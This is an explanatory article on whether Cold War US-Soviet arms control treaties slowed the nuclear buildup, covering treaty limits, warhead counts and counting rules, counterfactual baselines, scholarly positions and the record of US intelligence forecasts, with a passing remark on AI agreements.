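# Did Cold War arms control slow the nuclear buildup? Counterfactual estimates and what they imply for AI agreements

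## Which treaties limited nuclear weapons, and how did the arsenals change?

Between 1972 and 2010 the United States signed a series of agreements with the Soviet Union, and after 1991 with Russia, that limited both sides' nuclear weapons. The first came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. The last, New START, expired in February 2026. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimated that the world had built more than 125,000 nuclear warheads since 1945, and that these two sides had built about 97 percent of them.

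Experts disagree about whether the agreements left fewer nuclear weapons in the world than there would otherwise have been, and there are figures to support both views. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox 2026), a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, credits arms control with massive cuts in both arsenals. *Arms Control in the Cold War*, a retrospective essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, concludes that the agreements of the 1960s and 1970s did not even slow the arms race.

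In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international agency a monopoly over almost all atomic energy. The Soviet government was working on its own bomb and was not interested. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space, but testing moved underground and the number of weapons kept rising. The speed of Soviet missile construction led the United States to negotiate about numbers. Norris and Cochran (1990), in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946–1989*, tables compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, put the Soviet Union at 1,053 launchers for intercontinental missiles by the end of 1969, up from 701 two years earlier, against 1,054 American ones. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the American aim in SALT was to slow the increase and eventually halt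 it; reductions were not yet under discussion.

### What the numbers count

Strategic nuclear weapons have intercontinental reach. They are delivered by land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles, or heavy bombers. Shorter-range weapons, such as bombs for fighter aircraft or missiles meant for a war in Europe, are called nonstrategic or tactical weapons. The line between the two groups is partly a convention. SALT left out both the Soviet Backfire bomber, which it treated as a regional aircraft, and the American FB-111A. Norris and Cochran also leave out the Backfire, but they include the FB-111A because it had a place in American strategic war plans.

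A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or mobile vehicle that a missile is fired from. Launcher counts usually include bombers. The warhead is the nuclear explosive itself. From 1970, a single missile could carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, using a technology called MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). The American Minuteman III, which went on alert in August 1970, carried up to three warheads.

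A missile force can have far more warheads than launchers. Each Soviet SS-18 sat in its own silo and was therefore one launcher, but the most heavily loaded version carried up to ten warheads. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945–1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists 308 SS-18s at full deployment. With ten warheads on each, they would have carried 3,080 warheads, more than the whole Soviet strategic force had carried in 1972.

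Negotiators therefore need a counting rule, a convention that assigns a number of warheads to each missile or bomber. SALT I did not need one because it limited launchers. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. Under New START, inspectors could check the actual number on a missile, but every heavy bomber counted as one warhead even though it might carry 16 to 20 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). The choice of rule affects the Russian total. Moscow's last declaration under New START, in September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate 1,796, largely because they include about 200 weapons stored at bomber bases.

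Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at the bases of bombers that could carry them at short notice. The stockpile also includes warheads that the military holds in storage, and the total inventory adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that at the start of 2026 the United States had 1,670 deployed strategic warheads, a stockpile of 3,700 and a total inventory of 5,042.

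These distinctions matter because the strategic treaties limited deployed forces. Kristensen and Norris point out that the treaties did not require anyone to destroy warheads and did not cover weapons in storage. A state could meet a limit by taking warheads off its missiles and storing them. Kristensen and colleagues think that Russia could in theory increase its deployed force by up to 60 percent by putting warheads back on missiles, which is called uploading.

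### The treaties

| Treaty and year of signature | What it limited | Main number | Did it enter into force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for land-based and submarine missiles, at existing levels | 1,710 launchers in the American force; more on the Soviet side | Yes, 1972 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Two defended sites each | Yes, 1972; the United States left in 2002 |
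| SALT II, 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower limits for MIRV missiles | 2,400 each, then 2,250 | No; the Senate never approved it |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Zero | Yes, 1988; the United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Strategic warheads, launchers and bombers | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 launchers and bombers | Yes, 1994; expired December 2009 |
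| START II, 1993 | Deployed strategic warheads; MIRVs on land-based missiles | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads | No |
| Moscow Treaty (SORT), 2002 | Deployed strategic warheads | 1,700 to 2,200 by the end of 2012 | Yes, 2003; New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads, launchers and bombers | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Yes, 2011; expired 5 February 2026 |

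Arms limits sometimes held without a treaty in force. The Reagan administration did not intend to ratify SALT II but kept to its limits until 1986 under a mutual understanding with Moscow. By contrast, both countries signed START II, but it never took effect. When New START expired, Russian officials said they would keep observing its central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

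The warhead ceilings are also hard to compare directly. New START's ceiling of 1,550 is 74 percent below START I's 6,000, but START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, while New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. The Moscow Treaty did not limit launchers, and Russia did not count stored bomber weapons toward the treaty's warhead limit.

The eight agreements also covered only part of the two sides' arsenals. The INF Treaty removed one class of shorter-range missile, but no agreement in the table covered weapons such as nuclear artillery and bombs for tactical aircraft. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia still has about 1,800 nonstrategic warheads.

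### The arsenals

The longest run of figures for the American stockpile comes from the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*. Counts of deployed strategic warheads up to 1989 come from Norris and Cochran's 1990 edition for the United States and their 1997 edition for the Soviet Union. The 2010 row combines a declassified American stockpile figure from Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) with rounded deployed totals from the same magazine's *How Far Is Down?* The last two rows come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces 2014* (2014) and from Kristensen and colleagues.

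| Year | American stockpile | American deployed strategic warheads | Soviet or Russian deployed strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 30,893 | 5,330 | 1,466 |
| 1972 | 27,296 | 7,873 | 2,550 |
| 1979 | 24,107 | 10,800 | 6,700 |
| 1986 | 23,254 | 12,386 | 10,212 |
| 1989 | 22,174 | 12,477 | 11,540 |
| 2010 | 5,113 (September 2009) | about 1,900 | about 2,600 |
| 2014 | 4,765 | 1,920 | 1,600 |
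| 2026 | 3,700 | 1,670 | 1,796 |

The American stockpile is the most certain of these series. The outside estimate for 1967 was 30,893 warheads, and the Pentagon's own figure, released in 2010, was 31,255. The deployed series is less certain. Neither Norris and Cochran nor American intelligence knew how many warheads each Soviet missile carried, so Norris and Cochran assumed the maximum load or the number in the treaty's counting rule. The Pentagon's unclassified estimates were lower for both countries. For January 1979, it estimated 9,200 American and 5,000 Soviet strategic warheads, while Norris and Cochran estimated 11,031 and 5,517 for the end of 1978. Both sets of figures still rise substantially. The later rows, unlike the earlier ones, leave out bomber weapons in central storage, so part of the drop between 1989 and 2010 comes from a change in method.

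The total Soviet stockpile is the hardest to estimate, because Moscow has released very little about it. In March 2026 the American government published an estimate of Russia's arsenal (about 4,600 warheads) for the first time in more than three decades. Kristensen and colleagues put the world total at approximately 70,300 in 1986, at the Cold War peak. Subtracting the American stockpile leaves about 47,000, nearly all of it Soviet, because no other country had more than a few hundred. This is a rough upper bound. The world total appears to include retired warheads, so the Soviet stockpile without them was probably some way below 47,000. Russia's stockpile was about 4,300 in 2014 and is about 4,400 now.

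Between SALT I in 1972 and SALT II in 1979, American deployed strategic warheads rose from 7,873 to 10,800 and Soviet ones from 2,550 to 6,700. By 1986 the Soviet count was four times its 1972 level. The dispute over the treaties starts from this growth, but warhead counts before and after a signing cannot by themselves show what a treaty changed.

The United States had 1,710 missile launchers in both 1967 and 1979, but the number of warheads on its missiles rose from 1,700 to 7,232, mostly because new submarine missiles with many warheads replaced older ones in the same tubes. The Soviet Union added launchers in the early 1970s, chiefly on submarines, but from 1975 its launcher total hardly changed while its warheads nearly doubled in four years.

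The American stockpile began shrinking before there was any limit on strategic arms. It peaked in fiscal 1967 by official figures and a year earlier by the Natural Resources Defense Council's. The decline came from nonstrategic warheads, which SALT did not limit. They fell from 18,484 in 1967 to 8,772 in 1986, more than offsetting the growth in strategic warheads. Over the same two decades, the American total fell by about a quarter while the number of deployed strategic warheads more than doubled, so quoting only one of those series can make the period look like disarmament or like an arms race.

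The arsenals fell steeply after 1986, though not at once. American deployed strategic warheads peaked in 1987, at 13,173, and Soviet ones in 1989. The American stockpile then fell from 22,174 at the end of 1989 to 11,012 at the end of 1994, the year START I entered into force. Over the same period, Soviet and then Russian deployed strategic warheads fell from 11,540 to 8,032. The American stockpile barely changed over the next eight years, and was 10,455 at the end of 2002. It halved again by September 2009, while START I and the Moscow Treaty were both in force, but neither treaty limited the stockpile.

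## What does it mean to say that a treaty slowed a buildup?

A treaty slowed a buildup if, some years after signing, a country had fewer weapons than it would have had by the same date without the treaty. The hypothetical arsenal without the treaty is the baseline, and the treaty effect is the baseline minus the actual arsenal.

Suppose a country has 5,000 warheads when it signs a treaty and 9,000 ten years later. If it would have built up to 12,000 without the treaty, the treaty prevented 3,000 warheads and slowed the buildup, even though the arsenal nearly doubled. If the country would have reached 9,000 anyway, the treaty had no effect. If it would have stopped at 8,000, the treaty made the arsenal 1,000 warheads bigger. This can happen when a government buys weapons to trade away in the talks. Bunn (1990), who defended treaties and edited the Arms Control Association's magazine, conceded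 in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* that negotiations are often used to justify new weapons as bargaining chips.

The warhead counts are identical in all three cases, so counting the actual force more carefully cannot distinguish them. Any error in the baseline also produces an equal error in the estimate of the treaty's effect. Someone who sets the baseline 2,000 warheads too high will credit the treaty with stopping 2,000 warheads that nobody was going to build.

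The measured effect also depends on the date of the comparison. A treaty might only delay a programme, so that the country reaches 9,000 warheads, the most it would ever have built, in year ten instead of year seven. The treaty would then have a clear effect on the size of the arsenal in year seven but none in year ten.

### Four baselines

Writers on arms control often don't state their baseline, and they use at least four different ones. The table applies each to the same invented country, with made-up figures for what its industry could build and what its planners thought they needed.

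| Baseline | Baseline force | Actual force | Apparent treaty effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at signature | 5,000 | 9,000 | −4,000 |
| Plans on the books | 12,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| The most that industry could build | 16,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| What planners thought they needed | 2,000 | 9,000 | −7,000 |

The level at signature is the easiest of these baselines to find, but using it assumes that without the treaty the country would have stopped building on the day it signed. In *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021), Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, compares the Soviet strategic force of 1972 with that of the late 1980s, which was more than four times as large, and calls this the opposite of what supporters of the 1972 agreements had predicted. That is a fair reply to people who promised that the Soviet buildup would halt, but it doesn't show how many weapons the Soviet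 Union would have had by the late 1980s without the agreements. It could have had the same number, fewer, or many more.

A state's plans come closest to showing what it would have built without a treaty. Armed services tend to ask for more than they get, so a plan can overstate that buildup. Officials who draw up a plan during negotiations may already allow for the expected treaty, in which case the plan understates it. Where no trustworthy plans are available, some writers extend the past trend.

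Estimates of a treaty's effect are usually largest when they assume that, without it, a country would have built as much as its industry could. The Soviet Union added 352 launchers for intercontinental missiles in the two years to the end of 1969, and at that pace it would have had about 2,800 by the end of 1979. *The Limits of Arm Control* (Asman 1983), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, gives the Soviet ceiling under SALT I as 1,618, nearly 1,200 fewer. But countries do not usually build as much as they can. The American total of missile launchers did not change between 1967 and 1972, when no treaty limited it. Industry could have built more, but the government chose not to.

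The number of weapons planners thought they needed is a judgement about how many are enough. Paul Doty, a Harvard professor whom Trachtenberg quotes, complained in 1975 that warhead numbers were growing toward more than ten times the level that had once seemed adequate for deterrence. Nearly every Cold War treaty fails by this standard. That may be a good reason to call the arsenals excessive, but it doesn't show what a treaty changed.

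START I can pass one of these tests and fail another. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, estimated that it cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and the warheads by 40 percent, a large reduction from the level at signature. But the Congressional Budget Office, in a report that Trachtenberg quotes, found that the treaty would only return both arsenals to their levels of 1982, when the talks began. Bunn, writing before the text was final, expected exclusions and generous counting rules to bring the overall cut nearer to 10 to 20 percent than the advertised 50 percent. He did expect a 50 percent cut in Soviet missile warheads, which he considered the most worrying part of the Soviet force.

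Bunn and Trachtenberg therefore agree on the arithmetic but draw opposite conclusions. Bunn saw START as a base for deeper cuts, while Trachtenberg counts it among arms control's unkept promises. Neither the 1982 level nor the level at signature is an estimate of what Moscow would have kept without a treaty after the Soviet Union broke up.

### Why perfect compliance can go with no effect

In the early 1990s several legal scholars and political scientists observed that states keep most of the agreements they sign, and that punishment has little to do with it. In a reply, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance was generally good but doubted that it showed very much, because a state can comply with a treaty by doing what it would have done anyway.

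They call the missing comparison the depth of cooperation. A deep treaty requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it, and a shallow one requires little or no change. Suppose the treaty in the invented example set a ceiling of 9,000 warheads and the country complied perfectly. If it would otherwise have built 12,000, the treaty had a depth of 3,000. If it would have built 9,000 or fewer anyway, the treaty required no change, and the country's compliance is not evidence that the treaty slowed the buildup.

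Cheating can make a treaty's effect differ from its depth, because depth depends on what the treaty demands and the effect depends on what happened. If the ceiling is 6,000 warheads and the baseline is 12,000, a country that cheats and builds 7,000 has broken the treaty but still has 5,000 fewer than it would have had without it. Critics of arms control emphasize Soviet and Russian violations. Those violations bear on trust and on which side gained an advantage, but they do not show that a treaty had no effect.

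Downs and colleagues illustrate the wider problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member has supported budget cuts that reduced rehearsals by 75 percent. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds few in either district and concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose which limits to negotiate. They seldom spend years negotiating a limit that they expect to break, so existing treaties probably overrepresent limits that the signatories were ready to accept anyway.

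The article supports this with a model of two countries that each want to protect their own industries with tariffs. Without an agreement, both set tariffs of 100 percent. The bigger the cut they agree on, the more each can gain by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Deeper agreements therefore need a threat of harsher punishment. A 5 percent cut holds if a country that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and describe tariffs rather than warheads, but the model gives a reason to suspect that treaties with weak enforcement are mostly shallow.

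Naval arms control between the world wars fits the model. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most compliance problems. The treaty let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but both ended up closer to 36,000 tons. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. This is a single case, but it contrasts with treaties that all parties keep because the terms require nothing of them.

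Downs and colleagues judge both SALT agreements to be shallow by this standard. SALT I froze launchers for land-based missiles at the existing level, including those the Soviet Union was still building, but it allowed more submarine missiles and put few limits on quality. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed land-based missiles with MIRVs to increase by 40 percent by 1985. With the cruise missiles that each bomber could carry, total weapons could increase by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues quote the arms control specialist Jozef Goldblat, who saw a "remarkable compatibility" between the limits and the programmes both sides had projected.

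They rate the INF Treaty and START as deeper, but they are unsure of that rating because any baseline drawn from Soviet behaviour in the 1980s describes a political system that no longer existed when they were writing. They point out that nobody would measure what NATO achieved by comparing Germany's conduct during the Second World War with its conduct afterwards.

The selection argument is incomplete because it compares the ceiling only with what a state planned when it signed, and plans change. Suppose the invented country planned to have 9,000 warheads and signed a ceiling of 9,000, but there was a one-in-four chance that a later government would want 12,000. If the ceiling held, the treaty would prevent 3,000 warheads in that case and none otherwise, for an average of 750. A treaty that only matches a state's plans at signing can therefore still be useful as insurance against a later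 buildup.

A separate question is whether a ceiling holds once a government wants to break it. Bunn offers some evidence that ratified treaties hold better than informal restraint. President Reagan abandoned the unratified SALT II with only moderate political damage, but his attempts to undo the ABM Treaty failed. Of the reciprocal gestures that Washington and Moscow made in 1963 and 1964, only the ratified test ban survived. Ratification did not make the ABM Treaty permanent, however, and the United States left it in 2002, after thirty years.

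### Four positions on the Cold War treaties

Most people who argue about these treaties accept roughly the same figures for the actual arsenals. They disagree about what force would have existed without the treaties, and the four main positions rest on different baselines.

In Knox's view, the treaties capped the arms race and then reversed it. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington also writes of agreements that capped and then reduced strategic forces on both sides. This view rests on the assumption that forces would have kept growing without the treaties. The Carter administration made the same assumption in 1979, when officials argued that the Soviet threat would be significantly greater without SALT. The assumption is reasonable for a force that had been growing quickly, but Asman quotes a statement by Harold Brown, the defence secretary, acknowledging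 that the administration did not know what the Soviets would do without SALT.

The claim that treaties reversed the arms race has a different weakness. CSBA says agreements became relatively easy to reach once the ideological rivalry ended. If so, the end of the rivalry might have produced many of the same cuts without any agreement, in which case a baseline that assumes continued growth would be much too high for the 1990s.

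**The treaties did little, or harmed the side that kept them.** Gray, the best-known academic critic of arms control, concluded in *House of Cards* (1992) that it had never worked because it never could. Bauer summarises his central paradox as arms control being impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. As an example of the unnecessary kind, Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) notes that the United States neither wants nor needs agreements with Britain or France. On this view, adversaries will only sign limits that don't change their plans. Gray's paradox is close to the selection argument, but Downs and colleagues thought better enforcement could make deeper treaties possible, while Gray thought they were impossible.

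The paradox leaves out hostile rivals that share some interests. In the 1960s, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both feared the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, argues that both halves of the paradox are overstated and that combining them makes people too pessimistic.

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, where Trachtenberg also works, is the newest statement of the sceptical case. Dodge argues that adversaries arm to serve their own political goals, with minimal regard for what the United States does. If she is right, the Soviet Union would have built the same force without any treaty. Her main evidence is that other powers did not follow when the United States stopped nuclear testing and largely stopped modernising after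 the Cold War. That evidence is stronger on modernisation than on warhead numbers. Moscow's deployed strategic warheads fell by more than four-fifths between 1989 and 2014. Dodge can point to the economic shock of the Soviet collapse, but a fall that large is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody reciprocated.

The claim that SALT harmed the United States also needs a baseline for American forces. Asman argues that SALT held back American missile defence, cruise missiles and the MX, a new land-based missile, while the Soviet force would have been the same size without it but with a different mix of weapons. In the terms used here, the treaty effect was positive for the United States and zero for the Soviet Union. This position is consistent and, if true, means SALT was a bad deal for Washington. But Asman's Soviet baseline has no more evidence behind it than the Carter administration's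 did. He says there is no reason to believe the Kremlin would have built more, but a lack of evidence for a larger buildup doesn't show that the Soviet force would have stayed the same size.

The sceptics also disagree with each other. Trachtenberg says that some agreements helped the Soviet Union deploy the weapons they were meant to prevent, and that Soviet offensive programmes sped up after the United States gave up its missile defences. But if Dodge is right that Moscow paid little attention to American restraint, then that restraint did not cause Soviet programmes to speed up either.

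**The treaties did less good and less harm than people claimed.** *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987) collected case studies that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had commissioned. A Los Angeles Times review, *Arms Control and German Fears* (1987), reports that the book found the achievements of arms control depressingly meagre, though treaties had reduced uncertainty about the other side's forces and made the competition more predictable. According to the chapter on SALT II, the treaty severely limited only weapons that the two sides did not really want or had not tested. The baseline is what each side intended to build, and the conclusion is that most limits were close to it.

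The same cases also count against critics' long-standing claim that treaties do harm by lulling the United States into spending less on defence. According to the *Foreign Affairs* notice of the book, its evidence suggests the opposite. Trachtenberg reaches a different verdict but describes something similar: one administration after another told the Senate that SALT I, SALT II and New START were safe only if Congress also paid for new weapons.

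**The treaties moved the competition into quality and technology.** A contributor to the volume by Carnesale and Haass called this the balloon theory, because squeezing the arms race in one place makes it bulge in another. The theory assumes that each side's total effort would have been much the same with or without a treaty, so a treaty reduces whatever it limits and leaves everything else the same or larger. Suppose that without a treaty a country would have had 2,000 missiles with three warheads each, for a total of 6,000 warheads. If a treaty limits it to 1,500 missiles and it responds by putting six warheads on each, the treaty has reduced the buildup by 500 missiles but increased it by 3,000 warheads.

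Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to found the theory of arms control, came close to this view in 1985. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports his complaint that the two governments had argued over numbers and neglected factors such as accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads per target. Cameron, a historian, adds that the competition in technology survived the treaties partly because American presidents needed better weapons to reassure allies and win over sceptics at home before they could reach agreements.

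This is compatible with the modest verdict of Carnesale and Haass, and the two together fit the 1970s well, when launcher totals levelled off and warheads multiplied. But proponents of the balloon theory cannot assume that every improvement in quality was a response to a limit. The Minuteman III was already on alert with its three warheads two years before SALT I. If a country would have put more warheads on its missiles without a treaty, those warheads are not a substitute for the launchers the treaty limited.

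### What else the treaties were for

The discussion so far has focused on the size of the arsenals, but many of the people who designed arms control did not think size was the main point. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if war came anyway, and to reduce the economic and political burden of staying ready to fight (quoted in a 2022 roundtable from H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of diplomatic historians). Having fewer weapons might help with any of these aims, but would not necessarily do so.

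The first aim, making war less likely, depends partly on how the warheads are arranged. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads on 100 missiles in silos, ten to a missile, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo. Either country could destroy all 100 of the other's missiles by firing 20 of its own, and would still have 800 warheads left. In a crisis, both would have a strong reason to shoot first. If the same 1,000 warheads were on 1,000 single-warhead missiles, destroying every silo would take 2,000 warheads, which neither country has. A treaty that moved both countries from the first arrangement to the second would make war less likely without removing any warheads, even if it let each country add 200 more single-warhead missiles. Real forces also include submarines and bombers, which make a disarming strike much harder, but this is the reasoning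 behind START II's ban on land-based missiles with several warheads.

Bernard Brodie, one of the earliest American nuclear strategists, did not accept the three aims. He thought war between the superpowers was already extremely unlikely and arms control could do little to change the odds, according to the Stimson Center's *Quote of the week*. He also thought that only very low numbers of weapons would make a war less destructive, and no Cold War treaty came near such numbers. By Brodie's argument, a treaty effect of a few thousand warheads, out of arsenals of more than 20,000 on each side, would have made a war little less destructive.

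Arms control has a poor record of reducing the cost of preparing for war. Doty listed lower military spending among the American objectives for SALT, but concluded in 1975 that this goal had moved further away.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) instead divides the aims of arms control by what people believe causes wars. Those who blame arms industries and the interests around them want disarmament. Those who blame certain kinds of weapons, above all weapons that reward striking first, want stability. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning limits that bind the aggressor more tightly than countries content with the existing order. Scholars have not settled what causes wars, so there is no agreed way to choose among the three aims. Anyone who judges an AI agreement will face a similar choice of aims.

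Some of the disagreement over the Cold War treaties is about these purposes. Trachtenberg and Asman mostly judge treaties by advantage, so they consider a treaty that left the Soviet Union in the better position a failure, whatever its effect on the total number of weapons. Bunn wants large cuts, but he also praises negotiated treaties because they can direct the cuts toward the most threatening weapons, which is an argument from stability. According to Maurer, agreements have usually succeeded when they served several purposes at once, and he gives the ABM Treaty as an example.

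The 1963 test ban is the clearest case of a treaty that did not limit the number of weapons but may have achieved something else. The book by Carnesale and Haass treats it as a disappointment, and the reviewer in the Los Angeles Times describes it as a kind of pollution law that did nothing to slow the development of new weapons. Cameron, drawing on other historians, sees it as part of a settlement over Germany. Moscow feared a West German bomb, which the ban made much harder to acquire, and in return the Soviet Union was to leave West Berlin alone. In his account, the treaty helped remove one of the most likely causes of a third world war. That claim also depends on what would have happened without the treaty. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, no longer wanted confrontation after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Berlin dispute might have died down anyway.

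## How do historians estimate the forces that would have existed without a treaty?

Nobody can observe the force that a country would have built without a treaty, so historians have to estimate it. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who cannot run an experiment can assess a cause in two ways. They can work out what would have happened in the same case without the cause, or they can look at similar real cases where the cause was absent. For SALT I, that means either working out how the 1970s would have gone without the agreement, or studying how weapons or rivalries developed when no agreement limited them.

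Both approaches are meant to make up for a shortage of cases. Fearon explains the shortage in terms of degrees of freedom, the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. With one rivalry and one proposed cause, that gives minus one, so the historical record alone cannot show that the treaty mattered. Historians can add an imagined case, which nobody can check, or a real one, which can be checked but may differ from the original in other ways that also affect how many weapons a country builds.

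The table lists the main methods that historians can use. "Too high" means that a method tends to overstate the force without a treaty.

| Method | What it measures | Typical error | Which way the baseline errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence projections | What foreign analysts expected | They expect new weapons too soon and in too great numbers | Too high from 1974 to 1986, too low in the mid-1960s |
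| Production capacity | The most a country could build | It treats ability as intention | Too high |
| Force plans and budget requests | What officials wanted at one date | Ambitions outrun money and engineering | Usually too high; too low if planners already expected the treaty |
| Archives and memoirs | What decision-makers considered and why | Missing files and self-justification | Either way |
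| Weapons or states under no limit | How forces develop without a treaty | The comparison case differs in other respects | Either way |
| Lapsed limits | What a state does once a limit ends | States may leave because they already want to build | Usually too high |
| Statistical models | Whether building departed from its earlier pattern | Other things changed at the same time | Either way |

### Rules for a sound counterfactual

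Officials have an interest in the answer because, as the political scientist Levy points out, leaders defend their policies by stressing the disasters the alternatives would have caused. There were no agreed standards for judging counterfactuals, so *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposed six criteria for separating plausible ones from implausible ones. Four working rules matter most for arms treaties.

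A historian should change as little of the history as possible, which is difficult because the treaty's absence also needs an explanation. Suppose the SALT I talks had failed because the two sides could not agree on how to count submarines. Relations would have stayed much the same, so a historian could reasonably keep everything else in place. If the talks had failed because of a crisis over Vietnam, both governments would also have had new reasons to build weapons. Comparing the real 1970s with that world would measure the effect of the crisis as well as the treaty.

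The imagined change has to be compatible with the facts that the historian holds constant, a requirement that Fearon, borrowing from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls cotenability. Fearon's example is the claim that the First World War happened because European armies overrated the advantages of attacking. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that if leaders had believed in defence instead, they would have faced a different strategic problem, which could also have led to war. Fearon adds that a critic has to show that the imagined change would have brought other changes that altered the result, not just say that it could never have happened.

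The historian should also state the causal link between the treaty and the size of the force. "Without SALT I the Soviet Union would have had more warheads" is hard to test. "Without SALT I the Soviet Union would have dug more silos and put missiles in them" is easier to test, because it names a particular decision that somebody in Moscow would have had to propose. So the historian should keep to options that decision-makers really weighed. A large force that Soviet planners costed and argued over is a better baseline than an equally large one that appears only in an American forecast.

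Finally, historians should test the link on other cases. If states generally keep building without a treaty, arsenals should have kept growing where no treaty limited the state or the weapon. Fearon finds that researchers with few cases typically combine real and imagined comparisons, using each to make the other more credible.

### Intelligence projections

American intelligence agencies forecast Soviet forces in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which set out their agreed view. Some NIEs projected both a Soviet force that stayed within treaty limits and one that did not. Subtracting the first projection from the second gives an estimate of the treaty's effect.

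This method has an advantage over a single forecast because analysts who overrate Soviet factories will probably do so in both projections, so some of the error cancels out. But a treaty ceiling limits how much cancels. Suppose a country has 5,000 warheads and would add 300 a year without a treaty, while the analysts expect 500. After ten years without a treaty, they forecast 10,000 warheads when the true figure would have been 8,000. With a ceiling of 7,000, the forecast and the true figure are both 7,000, so the analysts estimate that the treaty prevented 3,000 warheads when it prevented 1,000.

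If a treaty held, nobody can check the forecast of what would have happened without it, but we can check how well the same agencies forecast what did happen. The CIA did this more than once. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* introduces a set of declassified documents that includes reviews from 1976 and 1989.

The reviews found that the agencies' forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In the early 1960s the agencies took seriously Khrushchev's boast that his factories would turn out missiles like sausages, and they forecast far too many. Satellite photographs then showed very few missiles, so analysts cut their projections. The Soviet Union began its huge buildup soon afterward, and the estimates of the mid-1960s did not anticipate it. According to the 1976 review, those estimates failed to convey how determined Moscow was to build a large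 force, however long it took.

The forecasts of launcher numbers improved once SALT began. By 1971 the analysts were basing their projections on the expected ceiling, assuming Moscow would respect it, and through the 1970s they forecast the number of missiles and bombers accurately. This is some evidence that the Soviet Union built up to the ceiling and stopped, but it doesn't show how far the buildup would have gone otherwise, because an agreed ceiling makes a force easier to predict whether or not it makes the force smaller.

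The analysts did much worse at predicting how fast the Soviet Union would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975 they predicted that it would replace over 90 percent of its missiles and bombers by 1985, but it replaced less than 60 percent. The 1989 review found that they had overestimated the rate of replacement in every estimate published from 1974 through 1986, in both the low and high projections. In 1985 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to replace virtually its entire intercontinental missile force within ten years. After more than a third of that time, about 10 percent of the force was new.

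Since 1970 the agencies had also predicted when 17 Soviet weapon systems would enter service. Their dates were too early for ten, right for six and too late for one. They had used the rapid deployments of the late 1960s as a guide, but the Soviet Union never approached that rate again. After missing one buildup, they seem to have expected another for the next two decades.

The agencies' high and low projections from 1970 to 1977 bracketed the number of warheads the Soviet Union later had. But in the mid-1970s this was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. Analysts expected new missiles with several warheads to arrive much faster than they did, and assumed about half the real number of warheads on each submarine missile.

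The 1989 review gave three explanations for the early dates: American analysts had misunderstood Soviet military requirements, some programmes ran into serious technical trouble, and the Soviets had slowed some programmes to conform to arms control limits. The last explanation implies that the treaties had some effect, though a slower programme can still end in the same number of weapons.

Because of these errors, a baseline taken from an American forecast of the 1970s or early 1980s is likely to be too high. It could be too low, though, if Soviet programmes were partly a response to American ones. In that case, both sides would have built more without a treaty, each reacting to the other, and a forecast that treated Soviet plans as fixed would miss this. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA history of its work on the Soviet Union, reports that analysts almost never allowed for this possibility. The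 1976 review, however, concluded that Moscow had pursued its goals steadily, without much concern that the United States might step up its own programmes.

### What factories could build

Historians also estimate baselines from production. They count the missile plants and shipyards, work out how fast these have delivered weapons, and multiply by the number of years. Stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium set a further limit, because a country cannot build more warheads than it has material for.

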